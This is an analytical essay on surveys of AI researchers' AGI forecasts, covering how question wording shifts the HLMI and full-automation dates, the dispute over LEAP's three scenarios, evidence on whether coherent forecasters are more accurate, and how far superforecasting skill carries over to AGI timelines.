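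The 2016 respondents seem to have been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. Their median date for AI matching the best students in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest, was 2051, with a 10% chance by 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human score was 90. The 2022 respondents had said 2027, which was much closer.

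The software forecasts also came fairly close. The 2023 respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch or fine-tune a language model by itself. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so those dates were probably only a year or two late. The forecasts for games and robots were too early. In 2016 researchers were 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2022, and expected it to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about the same time. AI had done neither by 2023.

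These errors suggest moving researchers' dates earlier if AGI means the ability to do intellectual work. The case is weaker for HLMI, which also includes physical tasks.

Researchers may also overrate the difficulty of their own work. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category of answer was computing and mathematics. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent in 2023 gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. AI may still be unable to do the job by then, but 5% looks far too low now that OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Knowing a job's hidden difficulties is usually an advantage, but here it may have led researchers to assume that the same things would be hard for a machine.

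### Which researchers to listen to

Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on HLMI forecasts, though they compared groups of only about 35 to 65 people. If technical knowledge determined the dates, we would expect veterans and newcomers to give different ones. Where respondents had taken their first degree mattered more. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. By 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. All of them could read the same papers, so something besides technical evidence must be shaping the answers.

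Researchers' specialisms seem to make little difference to their forecasts. In 2023, researchers who had published at the two conferences in the original survey gave almost the same date for HLMI as those who had published only at the four venues added that year. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which the median date was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among other AI experts, compared with 2057 in their own survey of machine learning researchers.

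None of these surveys isolates people who work on frontier models. These people come closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because they run the largest experiments and see the results first. They can check a prediction that a method will soon stop improving against the newest training run. The high expectations of Anthropic's staff may partly reflect that experience, although many of them don't train models.

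When a definition of AGI covers many kinds of work, specialists in other fields are worth asking about the difficulties in their own. A system has to manage even the hardest required task, and a roboticist or a medical researcher may know of a difficulty that nobody training language models has met. These specialists' forecasts of when AGI will arrive are less useful, since they may not follow progress in the areas where AI is moving fastest.

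Many academics doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reports that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. If AGI needs an ability that today's systems lack, such as learning a new job from a few weeks' experience, extrapolating from rising benchmark scores may not show how far away it is. The doubters could be right about this even though they underestimated progress in mathematics.

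But the survey question didn't ask for a date, and a respondent could think that scaling alone will fail and still expect AGI by 2030, because labs keep adding new methods. Reasoning models, for example, were more than a bigger version of GPT-4. Doubters would be easier to assess if they named a task that current methods can't learn and said how long that would remain true. Their technical knowledge should help them choose the task well, and everyone else could check within a year or two.

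## How question wording changes AI researchers' answers

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, some AI researchers gave a 50% date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while others gave 2116 for very nearly the same event. Both groups answered in the same month and could read the same papers, but their questions were worded differently and followed different earlier questions.

### How the 2023 survey worked

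AI Impacts sent a survey to about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. It offered each invitee $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AGI would have no special reason to reply. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the results in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

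Each respondent saw only some of the questions, chosen at random. For questions about when AI would reach a milestone, AI Impacts also assigned each person at random to one of two wordings:

- **Fixed probabilities:** In how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the milestone?
- **Fixed years:** How likely is the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years?

(For every milestone except HLMI the last period was 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the results would stay comparable.)

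Respondents were randomly assigned to the two wordings, so the two groups should hold the same beliefs on average. A large and consistent difference between their answers must therefore come from the wording.

Either wording produces three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues turned these into a single date in three steps:

1. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve that rises from 0% towards 100%, and two numbers fix its shape. They chose the curve with the smallest squared differences from the probabilities in the person's answers.
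2. For each future year, they averaged the probabilities on everyone's curves.
3. They looked for the year in which the average reached 50%.

For HLMI, 1,714 people gave usable answers, and the average reached 50% after 24 years, in 2047.

An average like this can hide a lot of disagreement. If half the respondents are certain that AI will reach a milestone by some year and the other half are certain it won't, the average is 50%, though nobody thinks the chances are even. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a similar split over the automation of all occupations. For 2080 and 2100, the individual curves formed one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

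### Asking for a year or for a probability

Respondents asked to name the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it at 2040, 17 years away. Answers from those asked how likely HLMI was by given years put the 50% point at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, because Grace and colleagues didn't know which wording produces more accurate answers.

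The fitted curves may have created this gap, so this table compares the groups using the raw answers, which Adamczewski also published. An early respondent is one who expected HLMI sooner than about 85% of their group did, and a late respondent is one who expected it later than about 85% did.

| Respondent | Chance of HLMI | Wait, when asked for years | Wait, when asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
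| Middle | 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| Middle | 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| Early | 50% | 7 years | 10 years |
| Late | 10% | 20 years | 40 years |

The middle respondent's wait doubles in the raw answers too, so the curves can't be the main cause.

The curves could still add to the gap between the two groups. People asked for years state their own 50% date. Of the people asked for probabilities, about half gave HLMI no more than a 50% chance even within 40 years, so for many of them the 50% date has to come from extending the curve past their last answer. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 2% chance within 20 years and a 10% chance within 50. A gamma curve through those two points reaches 50% after about 160 years, while a log-normal curve, another standard choice, takes about 230. The respondent's answers don't favour either curve.

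A gamma curve also has only two parameters, so it can't always fit all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. Where the fit was bad, the curve tended to match two answers and miss the 10% or the 90% one. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

But when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers exactly, the average hardly moved. A rough check on the HLMI answers supports this. People asked for probabilities gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between them crosses 50% at about 35 years, almost the same as the 34 years from the fitted curves. The fitting badly distorts some individuals' forecasts but seems to add very little to the gap between the groups.

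Grace and colleagues don't say why people asked for probabilities give later dates. One possible reason is that asking "how many years until" a milestone implies that it will happen. A doubter asked this has to write a very large number or "never" (which the researchers recorded as 100 million years), while a doubter asked for probabilities can write 0%. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the early respondents in the table, who were hardly doubters, gave later dates when asked for probabilities.

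People asked for a number of years may also give a conventional answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a pattern in which forecasters put AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked, though the evidence comes from a small dataset. The middle answer of 20 years is at the centre of that range.

The years that AI Impacts listed may have influenced the other group in a similar way. Someone without a firm view might assume that 10, 20 and 40 years cover the plausible range and give low, medium and fairly high probabilities. The median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%, which fits this explanation. If people did reason this way, a list of 5, 10 and 20 years would have produced earlier forecasts. AI Impacts could test this by varying the list.

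Question wording also changed forecasts of when machines could do the job of a shop assistant. Among respondents asked for probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. Among those asked for years, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier. Everyone knows what shop assistants do, so the effect can't be due to the vagueness of a term like HLMI.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT spread around the world, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. That change made the survey famous, but changing the question's wording moves the date more, by 17 years.

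### Every task and every occupation

The HLMI question covered every task. AI Impacts asked another group about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions depend on what machines could do, even if nobody adopts them.

These answers ought to fit together in a particular way. Take any occupation, such as nursing. A nurse's job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the nurse's job too. The same goes for every other occupation. Any future with HLMI is therefore also a future with FAOL, and for any date:

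chance of FAOL by that date ≥ chance of HLMI by that date

FAOL could even come first, since some tasks aren't part of anybody's job. The respondents' answers went the other way, by a wide margin:

| | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance within 10 years | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Average chance within 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| Middle answer for the wait until a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
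| Published date for a 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |

The first three rows are raw answers, so the contradiction doesn't depend on curves either. The exact date of 2116 partly depends on them, because it is 93 years after the survey and nobody in the fixed-years group answered a question about anything more than 50 years away.

In Adamczewski's version of the original calculation, the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) doesn't reach 20% until 2051. So for 2047 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task, but less than a 20% chance that they would do so at every job. Taken literally, these answers imply at least a 30% chance that by 2047 machines will be better than people at every task but still unable to take over some occupation.

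AI Impacts randomly assigned the questions, so the contradiction is probably between two groups of researchers rather than within any one person's views. It still counts against the forecasts, because two random groups of researchers should agree on average. If the HLMI group had received the FAOL question, they would presumably have answered around 2116.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out that the questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so people asked about FAOL could allow for a war or a collapse in research funding.

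This instruction can't explain much. The HLMI answers imply that FAOL has at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 if there is no major disruption to science. For the overall chance to be below 20%, the chance of avoiding disruption would have to be below 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. Respondents would have to put the chance of a major disruption by 2047 above 60%, and nothing else in the survey suggests that they are that pessimistic.

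The other difference is that before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked respondents when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. FAOL can't happen before machines can do the hardest job, so anyone who had just given a late date for that job had to give one at least as late for FAOL to be consistent. People asked about "every task" weren't prompted to think of the hardest one. Many of them may have pictured a typical task, or the tasks that AI was learning in 2023.

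This explanation is the more convincing of the two, but it doesn't settle which date is better. A question about "every" task requires people to think of the hardest case, which favours the later date. But someone who has spent several minutes imagining a robot surgeon may overestimate the difficulty.

In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest two possible misreadings, based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may assume that occupations include physical work but tasks don't. They may also take FAOL to mean that employers have actually replaced everyone, although the question told them to ignore adoption. Under either misreading, the 2116 forecast would be for something that comes later than HLMI, which would remove part of the contradiction.

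The preprint also calls the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. Someone might think of a task as a short, self-contained piece of work, such as reading a scan, and of a job as months of deciding what to do next. They could then expect, without contradiction, that machines will be able to do every task decades before they can do every job. The question is easy to misread this way, but deciding what to do next is also a task, so this reading doesn't fit the definition.

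These differences always occur together in the survey, so its results can't show how much each one matters. If half of the people who get the HLMI question were asked about truck drivers and surgeons first, comparing the two halves would show how much the order matters.

AI Impacts also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If that pace continued, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is only weak support for the earlier date, because AI areas such as speech recognition may reach human level long before machines can do every task.

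### Earlier surveys, a reanalysis and a missing wave

Neither effect was a fluke of 2023. AI Impacts had asked almost identical questions in 2016 and 2022, and both times the people asked for probabilities gave later dates than the people asked for years. The gap between tasks and occupations was even wider than in 2023:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
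| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in a separate 2019 study. The main result was a 50% chance by 2060 of machines that can do almost every task, in line with the HLMI dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys. But the study has no matching date for occupations, so it doesn't show whether the contradiction also existed in 2019.

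Because AI Impacts has kept its wording the same, its surveys are better for measuring changes in opinion than for predicting a date. Among people asked for years, the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI shrank by about 12 years between 2022 and 2023 (confidence interval 8 to 17, excluding the most extreme answers). The wait for FAOL shrank by about 38 years (interval 13 to 62). The wording can't explain these changes. In 2023, even the people asked for probabilities, who gave later dates, expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 for both groups combined in 2022.

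In December 2024 AI Impacts published a reanalysis by Adamczewski, which treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. For each year, he also took the median of the individual curves, whereas Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. The result is a 20% chance by 2048 that machines could do all tasks or occupations, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

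He pooled the questions partly because of how other people use the survey. Among 20 academic works that cited it, he found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, so readers wouldn't have learned from them that the survey's FAOL date was 69 years later. The seventh gave both.

That is a good reason to report both dates, but a weaker reason to replace them with 2073. Pooling would make sense if the two questions measured the same belief equally well, with errors in opposite directions. If FAOL respondents were forecasting adoption, or HLMI respondents weren't thinking about physical work, the pooled date mixes forecasts of different things. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the pooling and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. The choice between median and mean matters most for later dates. With the mean, the FAOL curve doesn't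 reach 80% until 2843.

His most useful suggestion is to show how widely the respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60%. Part of that range comes from the wording, and he notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say the experts disagree.

In October 2025 Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey had been run again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon", but they don't seem to be public yet. The same page lists inconsistent answers first among the survey's serious weaknesses. Until the new results appear, it's unclear whether researchers' answers have become more consistent as AGI has come to seem less remote.

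### Percentages and one-in-X answers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, found a much larger wording effect in a study of extinction risk published in 2023. The participants were college graduates, not AI researchers. Some gave the risk as a percentage. Others first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, the two groups' answers about AI differed by a factor of almost a million. For comparison, a 5% risk is a million times as large as a risk of 1 in 20 million.

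The study changed both the answer format and the examples. Percentages make tiny risks awkward to express because most people think in whole numbers, which leaves them nothing between 0% and 1%. The examples give people something to compare with but may lower their answers. Someone who has just read about lightning may feel that human extinction must be even less likely.

This result could cast doubt on AI Impacts' own surveys, whose respondents give a median of 5% or 10% for extinction or something similarly bad, but AI Impacts argues against relying on it. It argues that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. The effect has also turned up only once, as far as Grace knows, and there is no evidence that one-in-X answers are more accurate. If reflection brought people closer to one in a million, researchers who have thought a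 lot about the subject should give lower numbers than others, but their numbers are similar or somewhat higher.

The point about whole numbers holds for people who have a definite tiny number in mind, but less well for those who have no number in mind and write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The point about reflection is also weaker than it looks because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people who worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

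For AGI dates, the answer format is mostly a problem for low probabilities, since changing it is unlikely to turn a 50% chance into one in a million. The median respondent gave FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years and a 2% chance within 20. When the format encourages whole percentages, 0% could mean one in 300 or never.

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

People can also change a forecast's meaning after respondents have given it. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a report on the panel's first three rounds of questions. In one round, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer.

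The Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the survey question, quoted in the post, had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

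A forecast of other people's votes isn't a probability of the event. Suppose Fay is certain that progress will be moderate and that opinion on the panel will be split, with 23% choosing "rapid". Gus thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist will choose "rapid", and otherwise none will. Both answer 23%, but Fay gives rapid progress no chance at all. An expected share of 23% is compatible with any probability from 0% to 46% that at least half the panel will choose "rapid". (The upper limit is a 46% chance that exactly half do and a 54% chance that nobody does, since 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23.)

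The phrase "best matching" weakens the connection further. A panellist in 2030 could choose "rapid" because AI has overtaken software engineers, even if it still writes bad novels.

Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios themselves. Panellists had to choose among three, and anyone who expected less progress than the slow one describes had no option that matched their view. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses whether the slow scenario is as modest as its name suggests. The scenario includes a claim about household robots, and Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, after the scenario's deadline. The Metaculus question has stricter conditions than the scenario, so the comparison is loose. But if even the slow scenario is ambitious, the list of options will make the panel look more optimistic than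 it is.

The institute accepted the criticism of how it had reported the answers. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The panellists were asked to forecast this percentage, not the probability of rapid progress.

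## Whether inconsistent answers justify discounting researchers

The case for discounting AI researchers' forecasts rests on the premise that people with a settled belief give about the same answer however a question is worded. Researchers' dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) move by 17 years when AI Impacts asks for probabilities instead of years, and by 69 years when it asks about occupations instead of tasks. On this argument, most researchers have no settled belief about AGI and make up an answer when surveyed.

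80,000 Hours makes a mild version of this argument. It suggests that respondents may not have been thinking carefully, and it is sceptical about their specific numbers. Grace and colleagues concede that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording greatly change the answers, even the average answer to a particular question isn't an accurate guide.

But the researchers' answers can't be entirely made up, because their score got clearly worse when Levermore shuffled the 2016 respondents' dates among the milestones. Someone can know that AI will write code before it performs surgery and still have no idea whether robot surgeons are 20 or 60 years away. The wording of a question could then move that person's dates by decades without changing the order of the milestones.

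The argument also assumes that people who contradict themselves forecast worse than people who don't. Psychologists have tested that.

### Do coherent people forecast better?

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, the chances of an event and its opposite have to add up to 100%.

Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a questionnaire that tests how well people apply such rules. In three forecasting tournaments, people who scored higher were more accurate, and these scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait the researchers measured. Ho and Budescu (2020) had earlier found a correlation of 0.41 between coherence and accuracy among 243 members of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. That is high for this kind of research, but coherence accounted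 for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy (0.41² ≈ 0.17).

AI forecasters show a similar pattern. FutureSearch compared nine AI agents and found a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) also reports a strong correlation, after leaving out models that did worse than answering 50% every time.

Making a forecaster coherent improves accuracy much less than these correlations might suggest. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that cut two measures of contradiction in an AI's forecasts by about 90% but improved the AI's Brier score by only 9%, from 0.152 to about 0.138. So contradictions seem to be mostly a symptom of poor forecasting.

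### Giving coherent people more weight

Group forecasts can also improve if people whose answers are more coherent count for more. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, using data from earlier experiments. In two of them, 58 students judged the probability of related statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether it was one of the two. Since they can't both have been first, the first two probabilities should add up to the third.

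Suppose a student answers 70%, 20% and 60%. The first two add up to 90%, which is 30 points too many. The closest coherent answers are 60%, 10% and 70%, each of them 10 points from the original. The student's incoherence score is the distance between the two sets:

√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17

One formula that Collins and colleagues tried gives the student a weight of e^(−10 × 0.17) ≈ 0.18, less than a fifth of the weight given to someone whose answers contain no contradictions.

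In the best case, weighting people this way reduced the group's average error by 21.4%, compared with giving everyone equal weight. In another four experiments, with 2,858 people, the best reduction was 38.0%. But those experiments asked people to calculate probabilities from figures they were given, so following the rules meant getting the right answer. Nobody can calculate the date of AGI that way, so the 21.4% figure is more relevant.

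The method works on real forecasts too. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* uses nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. It reports a significant gain in accuracy from weighting these people by their likely credibility.

Two complications matter for AGI. First, a person's coherence on one topic was a poor guide to their accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted the students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the improvement was small or absent. Second, some people are coherent and wrong. Four participants in the later experiments answered 50% to everything, which broke no rules. Collins and colleagues also warn about "false experts", who are certain of a wrong answer and therefore never contradict themselves. An enthusiast who is sure that AGI will arrive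 in 2027 will give that date for both tasks and occupations, and so would pass a coherence test that a thoughtful doubter might fail.

### The contradiction is between groups

The biggest problem with applying this research to AI Impacts' surveys is that it scores individuals, while the surveys' contradiction is between two groups who answered different questions. Nobody can identify which researchers gave incompatible dates for tasks and occupations in order to give them less weight.

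Even a survey that asked everyone both questions might not reveal the problem. Suppose one researcher is asked about tasks first, says 2047, and then repeats 2047 for occupations to be consistent. Another is asked about occupations first, says 2116, and repeats that for tasks. Each researcher's answers are coherent, but both would have given a different date if the questions had come in the other order.

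More than nine in ten respondents gave probabilities that rose over time, as they should. That is an easy test, but the result doesn't suggest that they can't handle probabilities.

The research therefore supports a modest discount, mostly by analogy. A track record is better evidence than consistency. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, sort the known signs of forecasting skill into five categories, roughly from strongest to weakest. Past accuracy comes first, coherence is in the third category with other behaviors such as how often forecasters update, and expertise in the subject comes last. Researchers' mixed record on AI milestones is a better reason to discount their forecasts than the effects of wording, and their publications alone are not enough to offset it.

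### Would other forecasters do better?

Skilled forecasters are more coherent than most people, but a question's wording can still affect their answers. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave two sets of tests to superforecasters, less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. The superforecasters came first or tied for first on all of them. Yet on three of five problems about updating a probability, fewer than half of the superforecasters got the right answer, and those who got it wrong were generally as far off as everyone else.

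Some results for superforecasters look like wording effects. Among superforecasters, 78% solved a problem about HIV tests that gave numbers of people, but only 40% solved a similar one about mammograms that gave percentages. The HIV problem also needed less arithmetic. In another test, Mellers and colleagues attached phrases such as "likely" to different events and asked what probability each phrase meant. The event affected superforecasters' answers about as much as other people's.

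Intelligence analysts, who judge probabilities for a living, also give inconsistent answers. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that their probabilities changed when a question spelled out the possibilities it covered, which is called an unpacking effect. Something similar may have happened to the AI researchers who had to think about truck drivers and surgeons before giving a date for all occupations. Making the analysts' probabilities coherent and then averaging them cut their average error by 61%, though some of that gain came from the averaging.

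None of these studies varied the wording of a question about AGI. In the published evidence, only AI Impacts has done that on a large scale, and only with researchers. Lab leaders haven't been tested this way. In interviews, they usually choose the definition of AGI along with the date, and never have to answer the other version of the question. Hassabis's "two to three years" might or might not turn into twenty if someone first asked him when a robot could replace a plumber.

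A randomised experiment is hard to run on one chief executive but would be easy to run on a company's staff. If Anthropic asked half of its employees about tasks and the other half about occupations in its next survey, we would learn whether insiders' early dates depend less on how the question is framed than academics' dates do.

Insiders may well be less sensitive to wording, since many of them have thought about AGI for years. AI Impacts' public data could partly test this. If the gap between wordings is much smaller among the few respondents who had thought "a great deal" about HLMI, then the instability comes from inexperience with the question, and people who think about AGI for a living probably show less of it. Until someone checks, it is unfair to discount researchers more than other groups for inconsistency, because only researchers have been tested for it. This doesn't make the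 researchers' date of 2047 any more reliable, but the other groups' dates may be less reliable than they look.

### What the surveys are still good for

The inconsistency undermines the exact median most. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate, but averaging only cancels errors that differ from person to person. If a question pushes everyone towards a later date, the average will be later too, however many people answer.

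Averaging answers across wordings can reduce this error. The two ways of asking about HLMI gave waits of 17 and 34 years. If researchers' real belief lies somewhere in between, the midpoint of 25.5 years is at most 8.5 years off, while either answer alone could be 17 years off. But the questions about tasks and occupations gave waits of 24 and 93 years, and their midpoint could be off by more than 34 years. The error could be larger still if both answers are wrong in the same direction. The published date of 2047 is the answer to only one question, so it would be a mistake to treat it as what the field believes.

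The trend survives better, because AI Impacts has kept its wording the same. HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. Those figures look incompatible, but as a share of the wait they are almost identical:

| | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 37 years | 24 years | −35% |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 142 years | 93 years | −35% |

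The match may be partly luck, because between 2016 and 2022 the predicted wait for HLMI fell by about 18% while the predicted wait for full automation rose by a similar proportion. A sensible rule is to believe a trend only when both questions show it, as they did in 2023 but not earlier. Even the 2023 shift shows only that researchers changed their minds after a year of surprising progress, not that AGI is near. Their predicted dates for 32 specific milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of those dates moved later.

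The surveys are most reliable as evidence that many researchers take early AGI seriously, since every version found a substantial minority who did. About 15% of respondents gave HLMI at least even odds within ten years, whether AI Impacts asked for years or for probabilities. When the question was about occupations, at least half of the people asked for probabilities gave full automation no chance within ten years. But the average answer was 6%, so the others must have averaged at least 12%.

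80,000 Hours compares this to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. The experts' disagreement is no reason to board. This is a good argument for preparing for early AGI, and a rough figure is enough, because the argument would still hold if the true share were 10% or 40%. But it doesn't show which date is most likely.

### What a better survey would do

A better survey would show respondents their contradictions and let them reconsider. Researchers did this in a survey on AI's economic effects that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, and 38 superforecasters. Participants forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 5% in those three scenarios can't coherently expect 6% overall.

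The researchers emailed people whose answers broke this rule or otherwise looked odd. They explained which answers were a problem and why, and said that nobody had to change a forecast they really believed. They then left out any overall forecast that was still outside the range of the person's own scenarios. This excluded the growth forecasts of 7% of the economists, 10% of the AI professionals and 8% of the superforecasters. With groups this small, the difference between the superforecasters and the AI professionals means little. Among members of the public, who didn't get a chance to revise, it excluded 35%.

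The checking barely changed the results. The economists' median forecast for growth by 2030 stayed at 2.5%, and their forecast under rapid AI progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. Contradictory answers evidently don't always distort a group's median. AGI dates would probably move much more, because anyone who gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations would have to move at least one date by decades to fix the contradiction.

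The same survey also avoided the flaw in LEAP's question about scenarios. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice, which is much closer to a forecast of AI progress than the share of the panel's votes they expect each scenario to get.

For AGI, a survey could ask everyone about both tasks and occupations, in random order and with unrelated questions in between. Collins and colleagues found that coherence is a better sign of knowledge when people can't easily see that two questions are related. Respondents would then see their two dates side by side and revise them. If people who started with tasks and people who started with occupations ended up at about the same date, that date would count as a belief. If they stayed decades apart, the sceptics would be right that researchers have no real belief about when AGI will arrive.

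Surveyors could also measure forecasting skill directly. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, far more than coherence alone explained among the Good Judgment Open members.

The drawback of careful surveys is that they take a lot of respondents' time. The economic survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour, and only 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it. AI Impacts' much shorter survey got answers from 15% of the people it contacted. A long survey may produce more considered dates from a less representative group, since the people most willing to spend a day on the future of AI are probably the ones who already expect a lot from it. AI Impacts could keep its short survey and invite a few hundred randomly chosen respondents to go through the contradictions in their answers for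 higher pay. Comparing the first answers of those who accepted with everyone else's would show whether they were unusual.

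## How far general forecasting skill carries over to AGI

Superforecasters have a proven forecasting record, unlike most AI researchers and lab leaders. But they earned it by predicting elections, wars and treaties a few months ahead, so it may be weak evidence that they can predict when AGI will arrive.

### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran tournaments in which five university teams forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won every year. After the first year it put its top 2%, 60 people, into five elite teams.

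In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) compared the groups' accuracy in the second year. They used the original Brier score, which counts the errors on "yes" and "no" separately. This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so someone who always says 50% gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. Lower scores are still better.

| Group | Forecasts made in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
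|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters did about as well in the first week as untrained individuals did in the last, when much more news was available. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) cites a similar result over a longer period: superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Luck can't explain this, because about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and only about 2% would have if scores were random.

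Some of the advantage came from teamwork, though. The superforecasters in the table worked in elite teams, where they shared information and criticised each other's reasoning. A superforecaster who answers an AGI survey alone may not do as well.

### Base rates, updating and aggregation

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. The project taught its volunteers to look for several sets of similar cases before considering the details of a question. According to Kokotajlo, when forecasters labelled the principles behind their forecasts, looking for similar cases was the only one significantly linked to accuracy.

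AGI has no obvious set of similar past cases to forecast from. A write-up by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describes how one team of forecasters split over this in 2022. Some members extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others considered the whole history of AI, about 75 years of work in which people had often predicted success too early. Both approaches are sensible, but they give very different dates, and a forecaster doesn't learn which to prefer by practicing with base rates.

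Superforecasters also update their forecasts often. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) found that how often people updated was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. The tournament rewarded frequent updating because it averaged each person's score over every day a question was open. Someone who reacts quickly to signs of AGI may recognise it six months before everyone else, but that's little help to a government that needs five years to prepare.

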